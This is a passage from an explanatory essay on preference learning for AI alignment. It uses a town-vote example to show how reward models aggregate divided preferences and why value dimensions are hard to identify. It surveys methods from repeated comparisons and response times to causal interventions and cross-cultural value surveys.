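Standard reward models and DPO instead rank options by something close to a Borda count, the share of comparisons each option wins. An option's share depends on which other options it is compared with. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the users give three replies rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second reply has the highest average, 5. The Borda count ranks it above the first reply when the third makes up 2% of the replies shown, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't fix this. Shirali and colleagues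 also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

### What a tie can mean

A tie has other explanations besides indifference and a strong minority. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three possibilities, which in the town would be:

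- Every resident is torn and might answer differently tomorrow.
- Half the residents always choose the clinic and half always choose the hall.
- Nobody has a preference, and they all pick at random because the ballot has no box for that.

It makes sense for a developer to average many answers if people are torn, to personalise if they are permanently split, and to ask a better question if they have no preference.

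Saravanan and colleagues describe the possibilities with three numbers. Score a vote for the clinic as +1 and a vote for the hall as −1. Then μ is the average vote, α is the share of answers that would have been "no preference" if the ballot had allowed it, and τ measures lasting disagreement. To get τ, one would ask each person the question many times, average that person's votes, and take the variance of these averages across people. Anonymous forced choices reveal μ exactly but only limit the other two:

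α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When a vote is tied, μ is zero, so τ and α can be any nonnegative values that add up to no more than 1. A 90–10 vote limits α to at most 0.2 and τ to at most 0.36.

We can find α by adding a "no preference" box, and τ by asking some people twice. Two strangers disagree more often than one person changes their answer, and the difference between those rates is exactly τ/2. In the lopsided town, two random residents disagree 50% of the time, but a resident who votes twice changes their vote only 27% of the time, so τ is 0.46. This shows that the disagreement lasts, but it may not be about values, because people may also consistently interpret the question in different ways, as Saravanan and colleagues note.

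### Asking the same people again

Two answers from each resident still don't show which building is better on average. In a balanced town, half the residents prefer the clinic by 1.66 and half prefer the hall by 1.66. The vote there is also tied, and residents also change their votes 27% of the time, but the clinic's average advantage is zero. A third vote would distinguish the two towns, because about 33% of residents would choose the clinic all three times in the lopsided town and 30% in the balanced one. Other pairs of towns, however, would still match after three votes.

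Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that the number of times each person must answer the same question grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the learner must detect. No method can make this number grow more slowly.

The obvious method is to estimate the strength of each person's preference, within the allowed range, and average the estimates. If someone's preference is already as strong as the range allows, random errors can only make it look weaker, and averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias. Detecting a gap of Δ this way takes on the order of 1/Δ² answers per person. A gap ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many answers from each person, while the best methods need only a fixed number more.

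Those methods rely on a formula for the strength of a preference. If p is a person's chance of choosing the clinic, the difference in reward is

log(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

The chance of choosing the clinic k times in a row is p^k, so streaks give an estimate of each term. A resident who chooses the clinic three times and then the hall scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. If the opening streak is for the hall, the score is negative. As residents answer more times, the average score approaches the true average difference in reward.

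The average score can approach the true value slowly when preferences are strong. With ten answers each, the average score in the lopsided town is about 0.25, which has the right sign but is a tenth of the true value. A resident who prefers the clinic by 10 chooses the hall about once in 22,000 votes, so ten votes can barely distinguish them from someone who prefers it by 5. Aiyer and Shao treat the maximum strength of preference as fixed in their result, and the number of answers needed rises steeply with that maximum.

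Another of their methods doesn't need many answers from everyone. It randomly decides how many of each person's answers to use, usually only one or two, and gives more weight to the rare cases where it uses many. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average. Even so, few datasets contain the necessary repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, even counting votes on different questions.

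The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, and the learner will then overestimate how strongly they feel.

Shirali and colleagues tried two other ways of using information about who answered. The first uses pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for it. This approximation works best when disagreement is mild. The second collects a vote from every type of user on each question and keeps only the unanimous votes, which can recover the average difference in reward exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are e raised to the sum of their differences in reward, and dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average. But this method requires knowing the types beforehand, and unanimous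 votes become rare as the number of types grows. They proved that, with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the chatbot directly must discard every split vote.

### Timing the answers

A website can measure how strongly people prefer one option to another without repeating questions if it records how long they take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility. They choose once the evidence reaches a boundary, b for one option or −b for the other. If we ignore the timing, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The timing adds information because, on average, the evidence reaches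 a boundary sooner when the preference is stronger.

Suppose an indifferent resident takes 5 seconds on average to vote. Under the model, someone who prefers the hall by 1 takes about 4.6 seconds, and someone who prefers the clinic by 10 takes 1 second. In the indifferent town, votes for either building average 5 seconds. In the lopsided town, votes for the clinic average 2.3 seconds and votes for the hall average 4.6, so one timed, anonymous vote per resident is enough to tell the towns apart.

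Echenique and colleagues' method weights each vote according to its response time, with large weights for fast votes. They proved that the average of these weighted votes approaches the average difference in utility. When the features are known, the method also recovers the average weight people place on each feature, but it doesn't estimate how those weights vary.

The test used data from 98 people who had repeatedly chosen between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The method used only anonymous answers to estimate the average of the weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 answers, its estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with that average, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a method that ignored time. The improvement was small because the method that ignored time was already accurate.

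The method's main weakness is that it requires everyone to have the same boundary. A cautious person waits for more evidence, so a slow answer could reflect caution or a weak preference, and one answer per person isn't enough to tell which. When boundaries differ, the method's estimate matches the least cautious person's boundary. Reading time causes a similar problem. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed delay, but not yet for one that varies unpredictably between people. For long chatbot responses, reading could take up most of the recorded time.

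### Rating each option alone

Comparisons show which option is better, but sometimes we also need to know by how much, even for one person. Suppose one chatbot gives better medical advice and another gives better recipes. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows that two people can agree on which response is better for every question and still want different chatbots, because they weigh the questions differently. Data containing only their comparisons would be identical for both people.

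Absolute ratings supply some of the information missing from comparisons. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the utility of each response follows a bell curve with its own average and spread. Comparisons can't determine the averages and spreads, because doubling them all leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues solve this by asking whether each response exceeds two fixed thresholds, called anchors.

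Let "acceptable" mean a utility of at least 0 and "good" a utility of at least 1. The percentages of people who call a plan acceptable and good are then enough to find the bell curve's average and spread (standard deviation). If 84% call the plan acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is 1 and the spread is 1. If 60% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is still 1, but the spread is about 4.

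However, this answer depends on the assumption that utilities follow a bell curve. Suppose that in the lopsided town everyone gives the hall a utility of 0, so the clinic is worth 10 to some and −1 to the rest. Then the same 31.6% of residents would call the clinic both acceptable and good, and the formula for the spread would divide by zero. The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good" and that a person's utility for one response is independent of their utility for another.

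In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the anchors came from other reward models and AI judges rather than the people who made the comparisons, so the experiments didn't test whether people use the thresholds consistently. With anchors from one AI judge, a small model trained on one dataset chose the better response 80.4% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Some of the gain may come from the AI judge's ability to recognize good responses. Using half the anchors worked nearly as well as using all of them, which would reduce the work if people had to supply them.

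| Extra data | Cost | What the method assumes people share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated comparisons | Several answers to the same question | The amount of noise in their choices |
| Response times | Almost nothing | Their caution |
| Anchor ratings | Two judgments per response | The meaning of the thresholds |

Response times are the easiest to collect but probably the least reliable, since caution and reading speed vary. Repeated questions take the most effort, but researchers can space them out so that people forget their earlier answers. It would make sense to repeat questions with a small group and check whether the easier methods give the same result.

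Researchers can add an assumption instead of data. According to Aiyer and Shao, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recovers average utility by assuming a kind of symmetry. If people's differences in utility between two options are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. The lopsided town breaks this assumption, and pooled votes would not show that it had failed.

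### Comparing strengths between people

Every average in this section treats one unit of reward as equally important for everyone. But as we saw with Ana's weights, the size of a reward in the Bradley-Terry model also reflects how consistently someone chooses. Suppose the hall's supporters really prefer it by 5 but choose five times as noisily as the clinic's supporters. Their votes would look the same, however often they repeated them, but the clinic's average advantage would change from about 2.5 to 3.16 − 3.42 = −0.26, so the council should build the hall.

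One could try to measure everyone's preferences in a common unit, such as money. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that when several units of this kind, called numeraires, exist, they may support different and equally justifiable social rankings. Suppose Ana would give up 200 euros or two hours for the clinic, and Ben would give up 100 euros or five hours for the hall. The clinic ranks higher when preferences are measured in money, but the hall ranks higher when they are measured in time.

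If strengths can't be compared at all, there is no average utility to estimate. The council could still use a rule that only counts votes, such as the Borda count, and pooled choices reveal everything needed to apply it. This removes the identification problem, but it also removes any reason to favour the clinic in the lopsided town, where the vote is a tie. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule based only on rankings can satisfy all of a short list of basic conditions for fairness and efficiency. Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers, which showed that allowing some comparison of utilities between people can avoid this impossibility.

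Some goals, such as helping whoever is worst off, require more comparability than an average does, because the council must compare how well off people are as well as how much they gain. Adding five to all of Ana's rewards changes none of her choices, but it may change who counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks the options the same way for every reward function that fits their choices. They add that choosing the weights is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

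### Which disagreements go together

Counting the dimensions of disagreement hardly requires comparing strengths between people. If Ana's unit of reward turns out to be twice as large as Ben's, her row in the table of people and outcomes doubles, but multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't change a table's rank. (If the analyst first subtracts the average row, the rank can change by at most one.)

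But the analyst does need to know which answers came from the same person. Suppose residents split evenly over the clinic and also over a curfew. If the same people want both, one number per resident captures all the disagreement, but if the two opinions are unrelated, it takes two. With ten evenly split questions, there could be one dimension or ten. The pooled results would be ten ties either way, because pooling keeps only the average answer to each question and the number of dimensions depends on how individuals differ from that average.

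*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives a similar example with choices between lotteries. Two populations have the same choice frequencies, but in one, half the people pick both of two particular lotteries, each in a separate choice, while in the other nobody picks both.

The extra data described above don't automatically solve this problem. Repeating one question shows how much people disagree about it. Response times give average weights, and anchors give an average and a spread for each response. To see which disagreements are related, the analyst must ask the same person different questions. Two questions per person can show whether opinions on the clinic and the curfew are related, but finding all k shared directions can take more answers from each person. The analyst must also account for the logistic curve, which can make one dimension of reward look like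 several in a table of choice probabilities.

A random code attached to each person's answers would be enough for all of this, without names. But if the developer deletes the codes, collecting more anonymous answers won't recover the lost information.

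## What would identify the dimensions themselves?

An analyst who has unlimited answers to varied questions, and knows who gave each one, can find the k-dimensional space that contains everyone's reward function. But the answers don't determine which k directions in that space are the values.

For example, suppose Gita cares only about liberty and Hugo only about equality, each with a weight of 1. A second analyst describes the town with axes turned by 45 degrees. The "sum" axis is a budget's liberty score plus its equality score, and the "difference" axis is its liberty score minus its equality score. Dividing both by √2 keeps distances the same.

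| | Liberty | Equality | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita's weights | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hugo's weights | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Low tax, scores | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Schools, scores | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.28 |

On the original axes, low tax gives Gita 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.9. On the turned axes it gives her 0.71 × 0.85 + 0.71 × 0.42, which is also 0.9. Every other reward matches too, so no vote can show which analyst has the right axes. One would report that Gita values liberty and Hugo values equality, while the other would report that they share one value and disagree about a second.

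The same thing happens with any number of dimensions. Let V be a matrix whose k columns are the shared directions, and let w be a person's weights, so their reward function is Vw. For any invertible k × k matrix R, replacing V with VR and each person's w with R⁻¹w leaves every prediction unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. R can stretch and skew the axes as well as turn them. It has k² entries, so with eight directions there are 64 numbers that no amount of choice data can determine.

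Eldagla and colleagues point out that, in Reward Basis Decomposition, a suitable R can give a column any cosine with a concept such as safety without changing any prediction. They therefore report only whole reward directions, which don't depend on R. When they need axes, they use varimax, a standard method that rotates the axes until most entries are either large or close to zero. Varimax always produces a set of axes, but they are the right ones only if the real values have that pattern.

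### When the shared space is enough

Many uses of value learning don't require identifying the dimensions themselves. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit makes the same predictions from the true features as from any invertible linear mixture of them. A developer who only wants to predict which replies the same users will prefer can therefore use either the true features or such a mixture.

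Anyone who wants to name a value or compare groups needs to identify the axes. If an analyst fits a model to each of two towns separately, direction 3 in one town need not correspond to direction 3 in the other. The analyst therefore couldn't tell from average weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on these directions which town cares more about anything.

The axes also matter for predicting what happens when one value changes. Suppose Gita reads about poverty and comes to care about equality as much as liberty, so both her weights are 1. Her reward is now 1.4 for schools and 1.2 for low tax, so she switches to schools. An analyst who had mistaken the sum axis for equality would add 1 to her weight on that axis. They would then predict rewards of 1.75 for low tax and 1.49 for schools, and expect her to stay with low tax.

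### Few weights, or no negative ones

One way to choose the axes is to assume that each person cares about only a few values. Gita and Hugo each have one nonzero weight on the original axes, liberty and equality, and two on the turned ones, so a method that penalizes nonzero weights would select the original axes.

Lachapelle and colleagues proved a general version of this for infinitely many tasks that share the same features, where each task here corresponds to a person. If the learner fits everyone's answers perfectly and gives each person no more nonzero weights than they really have, then under some further conditions it recovers the true features, apart from their order and scale.

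One of these conditions is that weights vary enough among people who care about the same features. Suppose every resident cares about exactly two of safety, liberty and equality. If they all split their concern evenly, the learner could use the three even mixtures as axes instead, and each person would seem to care about only one thing. If the splits vary from person to person, those axes no longer reduce everyone's values to a single concern.

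It isn't clear that people's values are sparse in this way. Much of the psychological research uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten kinds and arranges them in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) serve similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, conflict. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), people consider even their least important values rather desirable. If so, few of their values have a weight of exactly zero.

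It may be more realistic to assume that each question involves only a few values. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) study hidden factors that each take one of a few levels, such as a skill that a student either has or lacks. Each test question depends on some of these factors, and the answers are independent once the factors are known. Under mild conditions, and apart from exceptional parameter values, the answers alone determine the factors and their links to the questions, up to relabelling. The method allows yes-or-no answers, which suits choice data, but a researcher would have to describe how much someone cares about liberty, for example, as one of a few levels.

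Ruling out negative weights is less helpful, even if each person's weights must also add up to one, as in LoRe. With two directions, everyone's reward function must lie on the line segment between them. Gita and Hugo could be at the ends of the segment, but a longer segment would also contain them. The analyst can rule out longer segments by assuming that, for each direction, someone puts all their weight on it.

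A similar assumption about questions is common in factor analysis, the branch of statistics that looks for hidden causes of correlated measurements. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) describes it as requiring every hidden factor to have a measurement that depends on it alone. In the town, one question would have to depend only on liberty and another only on equality.

### Independent values

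An analyst could also assume that people's weights on different values are statistically independent. If residents' weights on liberty and equality are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the residents fill a square on a graph. On the turned axes they fill a diamond, where anyone at the far end of one axis must be near the middle of the other. The turned weights are not independent, so the analyst can reject those axes. But if both weights follow bell curves with the same spread, the residents form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and the analyst can't use independence to tell the original axes from the turned ones.

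Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this approach works for linear mixtures of independent factors, provided they don't follow bell curves. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that it fails if the link between values and answers can be any function. Two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density can be transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on every old factor almost everywhere. One way is to convert each factor to the same bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud of points, and convert back. With a matching change to the function, the new factors produce exactly the same data.

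The theorem doesn't rule out learning the factors with other assumptions. To test six existing methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers also found no reliable way to recognise the good models without knowing the true factors.

It is doubtful that the dimensions of human values are independent, even in the linear case. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, note that distinct things often occur together, like sinks and mirrors in photographs. Schwartz's circle implies that values are also correlated, and *Social values as arguments* reports that correlations between importance ratings in over 70 nations support this. An analyst who required independent axes would have to replace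 the correlated values with mixtures of them.

### Something that shifts the values

The analyst may also know something about people that goes with differences in their values, such as their age group. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, showed when this is enough, even if the link between values and answers isn't linear. Apart from technical conditions on smoothness and noise, their theorem requires that:

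- Within each group, the k values are independent, and each follows a distribution from a broad class that includes the bell curve. The groups may differ in s numbers per value, such as its average and spread.
- The same function turns values into answers in every group, and different combinations of values never give the same answers, apart from added noise.
- There are at least ks + 1 groups, and the differences between them change the ks numbers in independent ways.

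If both the average and the spread of each of ten values can change, the analyst needs 21 groups. With the theorem alone, the analyst can recover the numbers that describe the values only up to a linear mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues give further conditions under which each recovered factor matches one true factor.

The values remain mixed if they follow bell curves and only their averages change between groups. Suppose the young care more about liberty and the old more about equality, but the spread is the same for both values in both groups. The graph then shows two round clouds in different places, and they stay round however the axes are turned. Adding more age groups like these would not help. If instead the young disagree more among themselves about liberty than the old do, their cloud stretches along the liberty axis, which shows where that axis is.

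Published findings are often about averages. For example, *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* cites research in which older people placed more importance on conservation values, such as tradition and security, and less on openness to change. To use the theorem, a researcher would also have to check how the spread of each value differs with age. The questions would have to measure the same thing in every group, which psychologists call measurement invariance.

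Even this might not be enough for yes-or-no choices. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed their result covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest the method can work for such data.

### Changing one value at a time

Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden causes, and how they affect one another, from what they produce. It allows values to be correlated, but usually requires data from situations in which something has intervened on them. Squires and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention on a hidden factor:

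- A soft intervention changes how the factor depends on its direct causes.
- A perfect intervention removes that dependence, though the factor may still vary at random.
- A do-intervention sets the factor to a constant.

They give an example with two hidden factors, which we can think of as concern for liberty (L) and concern for equality (E). A survey records two answers, and there are two explanations of how people's concerns produce them.

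| | Effect of E on L | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | Raising E by 1 lowers L by 1 | −2L + 2E | 2L − E |
| Explanation B | None | −2L + 4E | 2L − 3E |

If equality (E) rises by 1, answer 1 rises by 4 and answer 2 falls by 3 under either explanation, so intervening only on equality can't tell them apart. Holding L constant while E rises by 1 would distinguish them, because answer 1 would then rise by 2 under A and by 4 under B.

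Squires and colleagues proved that when everything is linear, data without interventions and data from one perfect intervention on each factor are together enough to identify the factors. In the worst case, identification is impossible if even one factor has no intervention. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) extends this negative result to nonlinear links, showing that intervening on all but one of the factors, one at a time, can't identify them up to scale.

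More general links may require more interventions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that one perfect intervention on each of two factors can be enough to identify them without assuming the link's form. For any number of factors, *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) uses two interventions per factor.

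Interventions that affect several values at once can reduce the number of interventions needed. Lee and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, this number can grow with only the logarithm of the number of factors, even if the researcher doesn't know which factors each intervention affects. For every pair of factors, some intervention must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The researcher also needs data with two levels of random variation, and the ratio between the levels must differ from factor to factor.

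| Link between values and answers | Interventions that are enough | Number for ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A perfect intervention on each value | 10 |
| Linear | Holding overlapping groups of values constant | 8 |
| General invertible function | Two perfect interventions on each value | 20 |

The figure of eight comes from numbering the ten values from 0 to 9 and writing each number with four binary digits. For each digit, one intervention holds constant all the values with a 1 there, and another holds constant all those with a 0. Any two values differ in at least one digit, so each is held constant in some intervention while the other varies. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) shows that so few interventions may not be enough if they randomise the values instead of holding them constant.

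Without such controlled interventions, an analyst may be able to identify the factors only partially. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers which factors cause which from more general differences between environments, but each recovered factor may still be mixed with some of its direct causes. If concern for security makes people more traditional, for instance, the factor the analyst calls tradition might include some concern for security. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that in other cases one can identify only blocks of factors, not the individual factors inside them.

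### What could change only one value?

Suppose a researcher wants to change only how much people care about equality. Their concern for liberty may change as a result, but the intervention must not affect it in any other way. Nor may it change people's options, their beliefs about those options, or how they understand the questions. A perfect intervention must also stop people's other values from influencing how much they care about equality. (If weights have to add up to one, raising the weight on equality lowers the others automatically, so the researcher should check that the ratios among the others stay the same.)

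Psychologists often try to influence values by priming, which means exposing people to something that brings a value to mind. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, participants unscrambled sentences about the environment to prime universalism. In another, students were more likely to cooperate in a game after researchers had primed concern for others. But most priming studies did not measure how important the value was to people. The students may have cared about others no more than before and cooperated because that concern was on their minds.

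Priming may also affect several values at once. *Psychological Balance Scale* cites an experiment in which endorsing health activated responsibility, strength, family and helpfulness. Schwartz's theory predicts that when one value motivates behaviour, it inhibits the value opposite it on the circle.

Other experiments try to change how important a value is to people. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 of them and concluded that such changes are possible. But 14 aimed at self-transcendence, the part of the circle that includes both benevolence and universalism. The rest aimed at other parts, at several parts together, or at the whole system. At best, these experiments might identify blocks of values. Only two experiments measured values again weeks or months later, so there is little evidence about whether the changes last.

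Persuasion can also change beliefs, which affect votes as much as values do, as with Carla and the flood barrier. If residents vote for the schools budget after reading that equality reduces crime, they may be voting for less crime and care no more about equality than before.

Life events can have larger and more lasting effects, but they are less precise. Russo and colleagues mention changes in values after starting university, becoming a parent, migrating and living through war. Parenthood may make someone care more about security, but it also leaves them with less free time, new expenses and a reason to learn about schools. People often choose whether to migrate or have children, so those who do may already have had different values.

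Perhaps nothing can change one value without changing others. Causal methods may still work, since a change in one value may cause the changes in others. But the theorems on interventions above assume that causes never run in a loop, which is false if wanting power makes people less benevolent and benevolence makes them want power less. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) acknowledges that assuming interventions on single factors can be overly optimistic in many applications, and this seems true of values.

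### Changing the options instead

Researchers can change people's options more easily than their values. For example, they could write two budgets that differ only in how much liberty they allow, then see which one people prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends a similar approach for chatbot training. It treats the prompt and the two responses a person sees as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. The aim is to predict what people would have chosen if they had seen other responses.

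This is possible if the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that pair, if people's preferences don't affect which pairs they see, and if every pair has some chance of appearing. Because nobody can show people every possible text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the last condition by assuming that the reward depends only on certain features of the text and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. They prove that people's average choice between new texts then equals their average choice between texts with the same features in the data. The town's original budgets violate the condition on combinations, because safety and privacy always add up to 1.1.

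Even an imperfect correlation between two features can make it hard for a model to learn their separate weights. In one experiment, researchers created artificial choices that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and following instructions a weight of 3/4. They trained reward models on data with varying correlations between the two features, then tested them on new data in which the correlation was negative. Accuracy fell from 64.5% for models trained without a correlation to 57.8% for those trained with a correlation of 0.9. On new data with the same correlation as in training, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. With unlimited data, the models could still have separated the features, but they had too few examples in which the features didn't vary together. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

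Another experiment simulated users who write their own prompts, some wanting helpful responses and others wanting harmless ones. When each group judged only responses to its own kind of prompt, all three types of reward model predicted a group's preferences for the other kind with less than 55% accuracy. They did better when the training data included more of each group's judgments of responses to the other group's prompts. A model that learned shared features and then scored them separately for each goal did better than the basic design, especially after extra training to remove clues about the user's goal from those features. But the experiment gave the models each user's goal, which developers usually don't know.

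These methods help a learner estimate how much each feature matters once it has the right features, but they don't identify the axes. If budgets can have any combination of liberty and equality scores, both of the town's analysts satisfy the theorem's conditions, because the reward depends just as fully on the turned features as on the original ones.

Asking for reasons might help choose between them. If Gita says she picked low tax because it leaves people alone, she gives the analyst evidence for a liberty axis that her vote alone didn't provide. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such explanations, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses them to separate the feature behind a preference from features that merely occur with it. But people may be wrong about their reasons or give the ones that sound best.

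A developer could also ask a language model to write pairs of responses that differ in only one value. But the model may change other things, and different models may interpret the same instruction differently. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions for writing pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as confidence or creativity, and calculated a direction from each model's texts. Across six qualities, the two models' directions had an average cosine of only 0.67. For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Random error doesn't explain the gap, since directions from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of at least 0.85. Eldagla and colleagues suggest averaging over several models or at least reporting which one wrote the texts.

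## Are the dimensions of value the same across cultures?

A learner that has found the right features in one country needs less data in the next only if people there care about the same features. Several researchers have proposed short lists of values that they expect to find everywhere. The most widely used is Shalom Schwartz's circle of ten values. In 1992 he derived them from what every society has to do: meet people's bodily needs, coordinate their dealings with each other and keep its groups going.

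| Part of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature) |

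The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Someone who quits her job to sail round the world pursues two neighbouring values, stimulation and self-direction, but gives up security, which lies opposite them.

Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel because the motives shade into one another. The number of values therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the circle, and they have used anywhere from two parts to 19. The 2012 list of 19 splits universalism into concern for equality and justice, tolerance of people who are different, and care for nature. It also adds humility and "face", the protection of one's public image.

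Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested this list on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Respondents read descriptions of what matters to 57 people, three for each value, and rated how similar each person was to them. The study then used multidimensional scaling to map the values, placing them close together if people's ratings of them rose and fell together. In the pooled data, the order of the 19 values around the circle matched the theory exactly. The separate maps of all 49 groups matched the pooled map on its first axis, and those of 40 groups also matched on the second. Three groups, in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines, clearly failed to match on the second axis.

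Before comparing the maps, Schwartz and Cieciuch rotated each one to fit the pooled map, since the data don't determine which way the axes point. Some researchers draw one axis from openness to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Others prefer the diagonals, which run from growth to self-protection and from personal to social concerns.

Values can form a neat circle even when two numbers per person are not enough to describe each person's values. Suppose 40% of the variation in each value's ratings comes from people's positions on two shared axes, and the other 60% is specific to that value. If the 19 values are evenly spaced, neighbours will have a correlation of about 0.38, and values on opposite sides about −0.39. Scaling would turn these correlations into a perfect circle, but the circle would leave out 19 further quantities for each person, one for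 each value.

People seem to tell most of the 19 values apart. Statistical models that treated these values as separate fitted well in nearly every group for self-transcendence, and in most groups for openness to change and conservation. For self-enhancement, the model met all the criteria in only 22 of the 49 groups, and tended to fit better in more developed countries (a correlation of 0.55). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is precarious, people need to pursue their own interests and have less reason to distinguish wealth, success and power over others. If so, the number of dimensions would depend partly on people's circumstances. The questionnaire's wording may also explain the poorer fit, since "have ambitions" and "be successful" are closer to each other than to the third description of achievement. Once the researchers allowed for such overlaps, the model fitted acceptably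 in every group.

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz found a similar pattern in European data, where the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies" (quoted in Strack and Dobewall). In China, however, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 9,590 people for *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* and found that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently.

### A map of countries

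Political scientists often use fewer dimensions. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker took ten questions from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and now covers most of the world's population. They averaged the answers within each of 65 societies and ran a factor analysis on the averages. Two axes explained 70% of the variation between societies. Inglehart and Christian Welzel later popularised the resulting chart, now known as the Inglehart–Welzel map.

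The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies at the traditional end put more weight on God, national pride, respect for authority and obedience in children, and are less accepting of abortion. The second runs from survival to self-expression. People at the survival end give priority to economic and physical security, report less happiness, trust others less, sign fewer petitions and are less accepting of homosexuality. (Someone may put economic security first because she is poor, so researchers also study migrants and changes of regime to separate values from circumstances.)

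The 70% applies to averages for whole societies. Even if 30% of the variation in people's answers lay between societies, the differences that the map explains would make up only 21% of the total. The axes that separate countries may also differ from those that separate people within a country. Suppose three countries are each split into two equal camps, and everyone rates the importance of liberty and equality from 0 to 10.

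| Country | First camp: liberty, equality | Second camp: liberty, equality | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |
| B | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |
| C | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

In the averages for the three countries, liberty and equality rise together, and a single axis explains all the variation between countries. Within each country, however, people who care more about liberty care less about equality. This trade-off forms a second axis, at right angles to the first, which accounts for 86% of all the variation. A machine that learned its dimensions from the national averages would therefore miss the main disagreement within each country.

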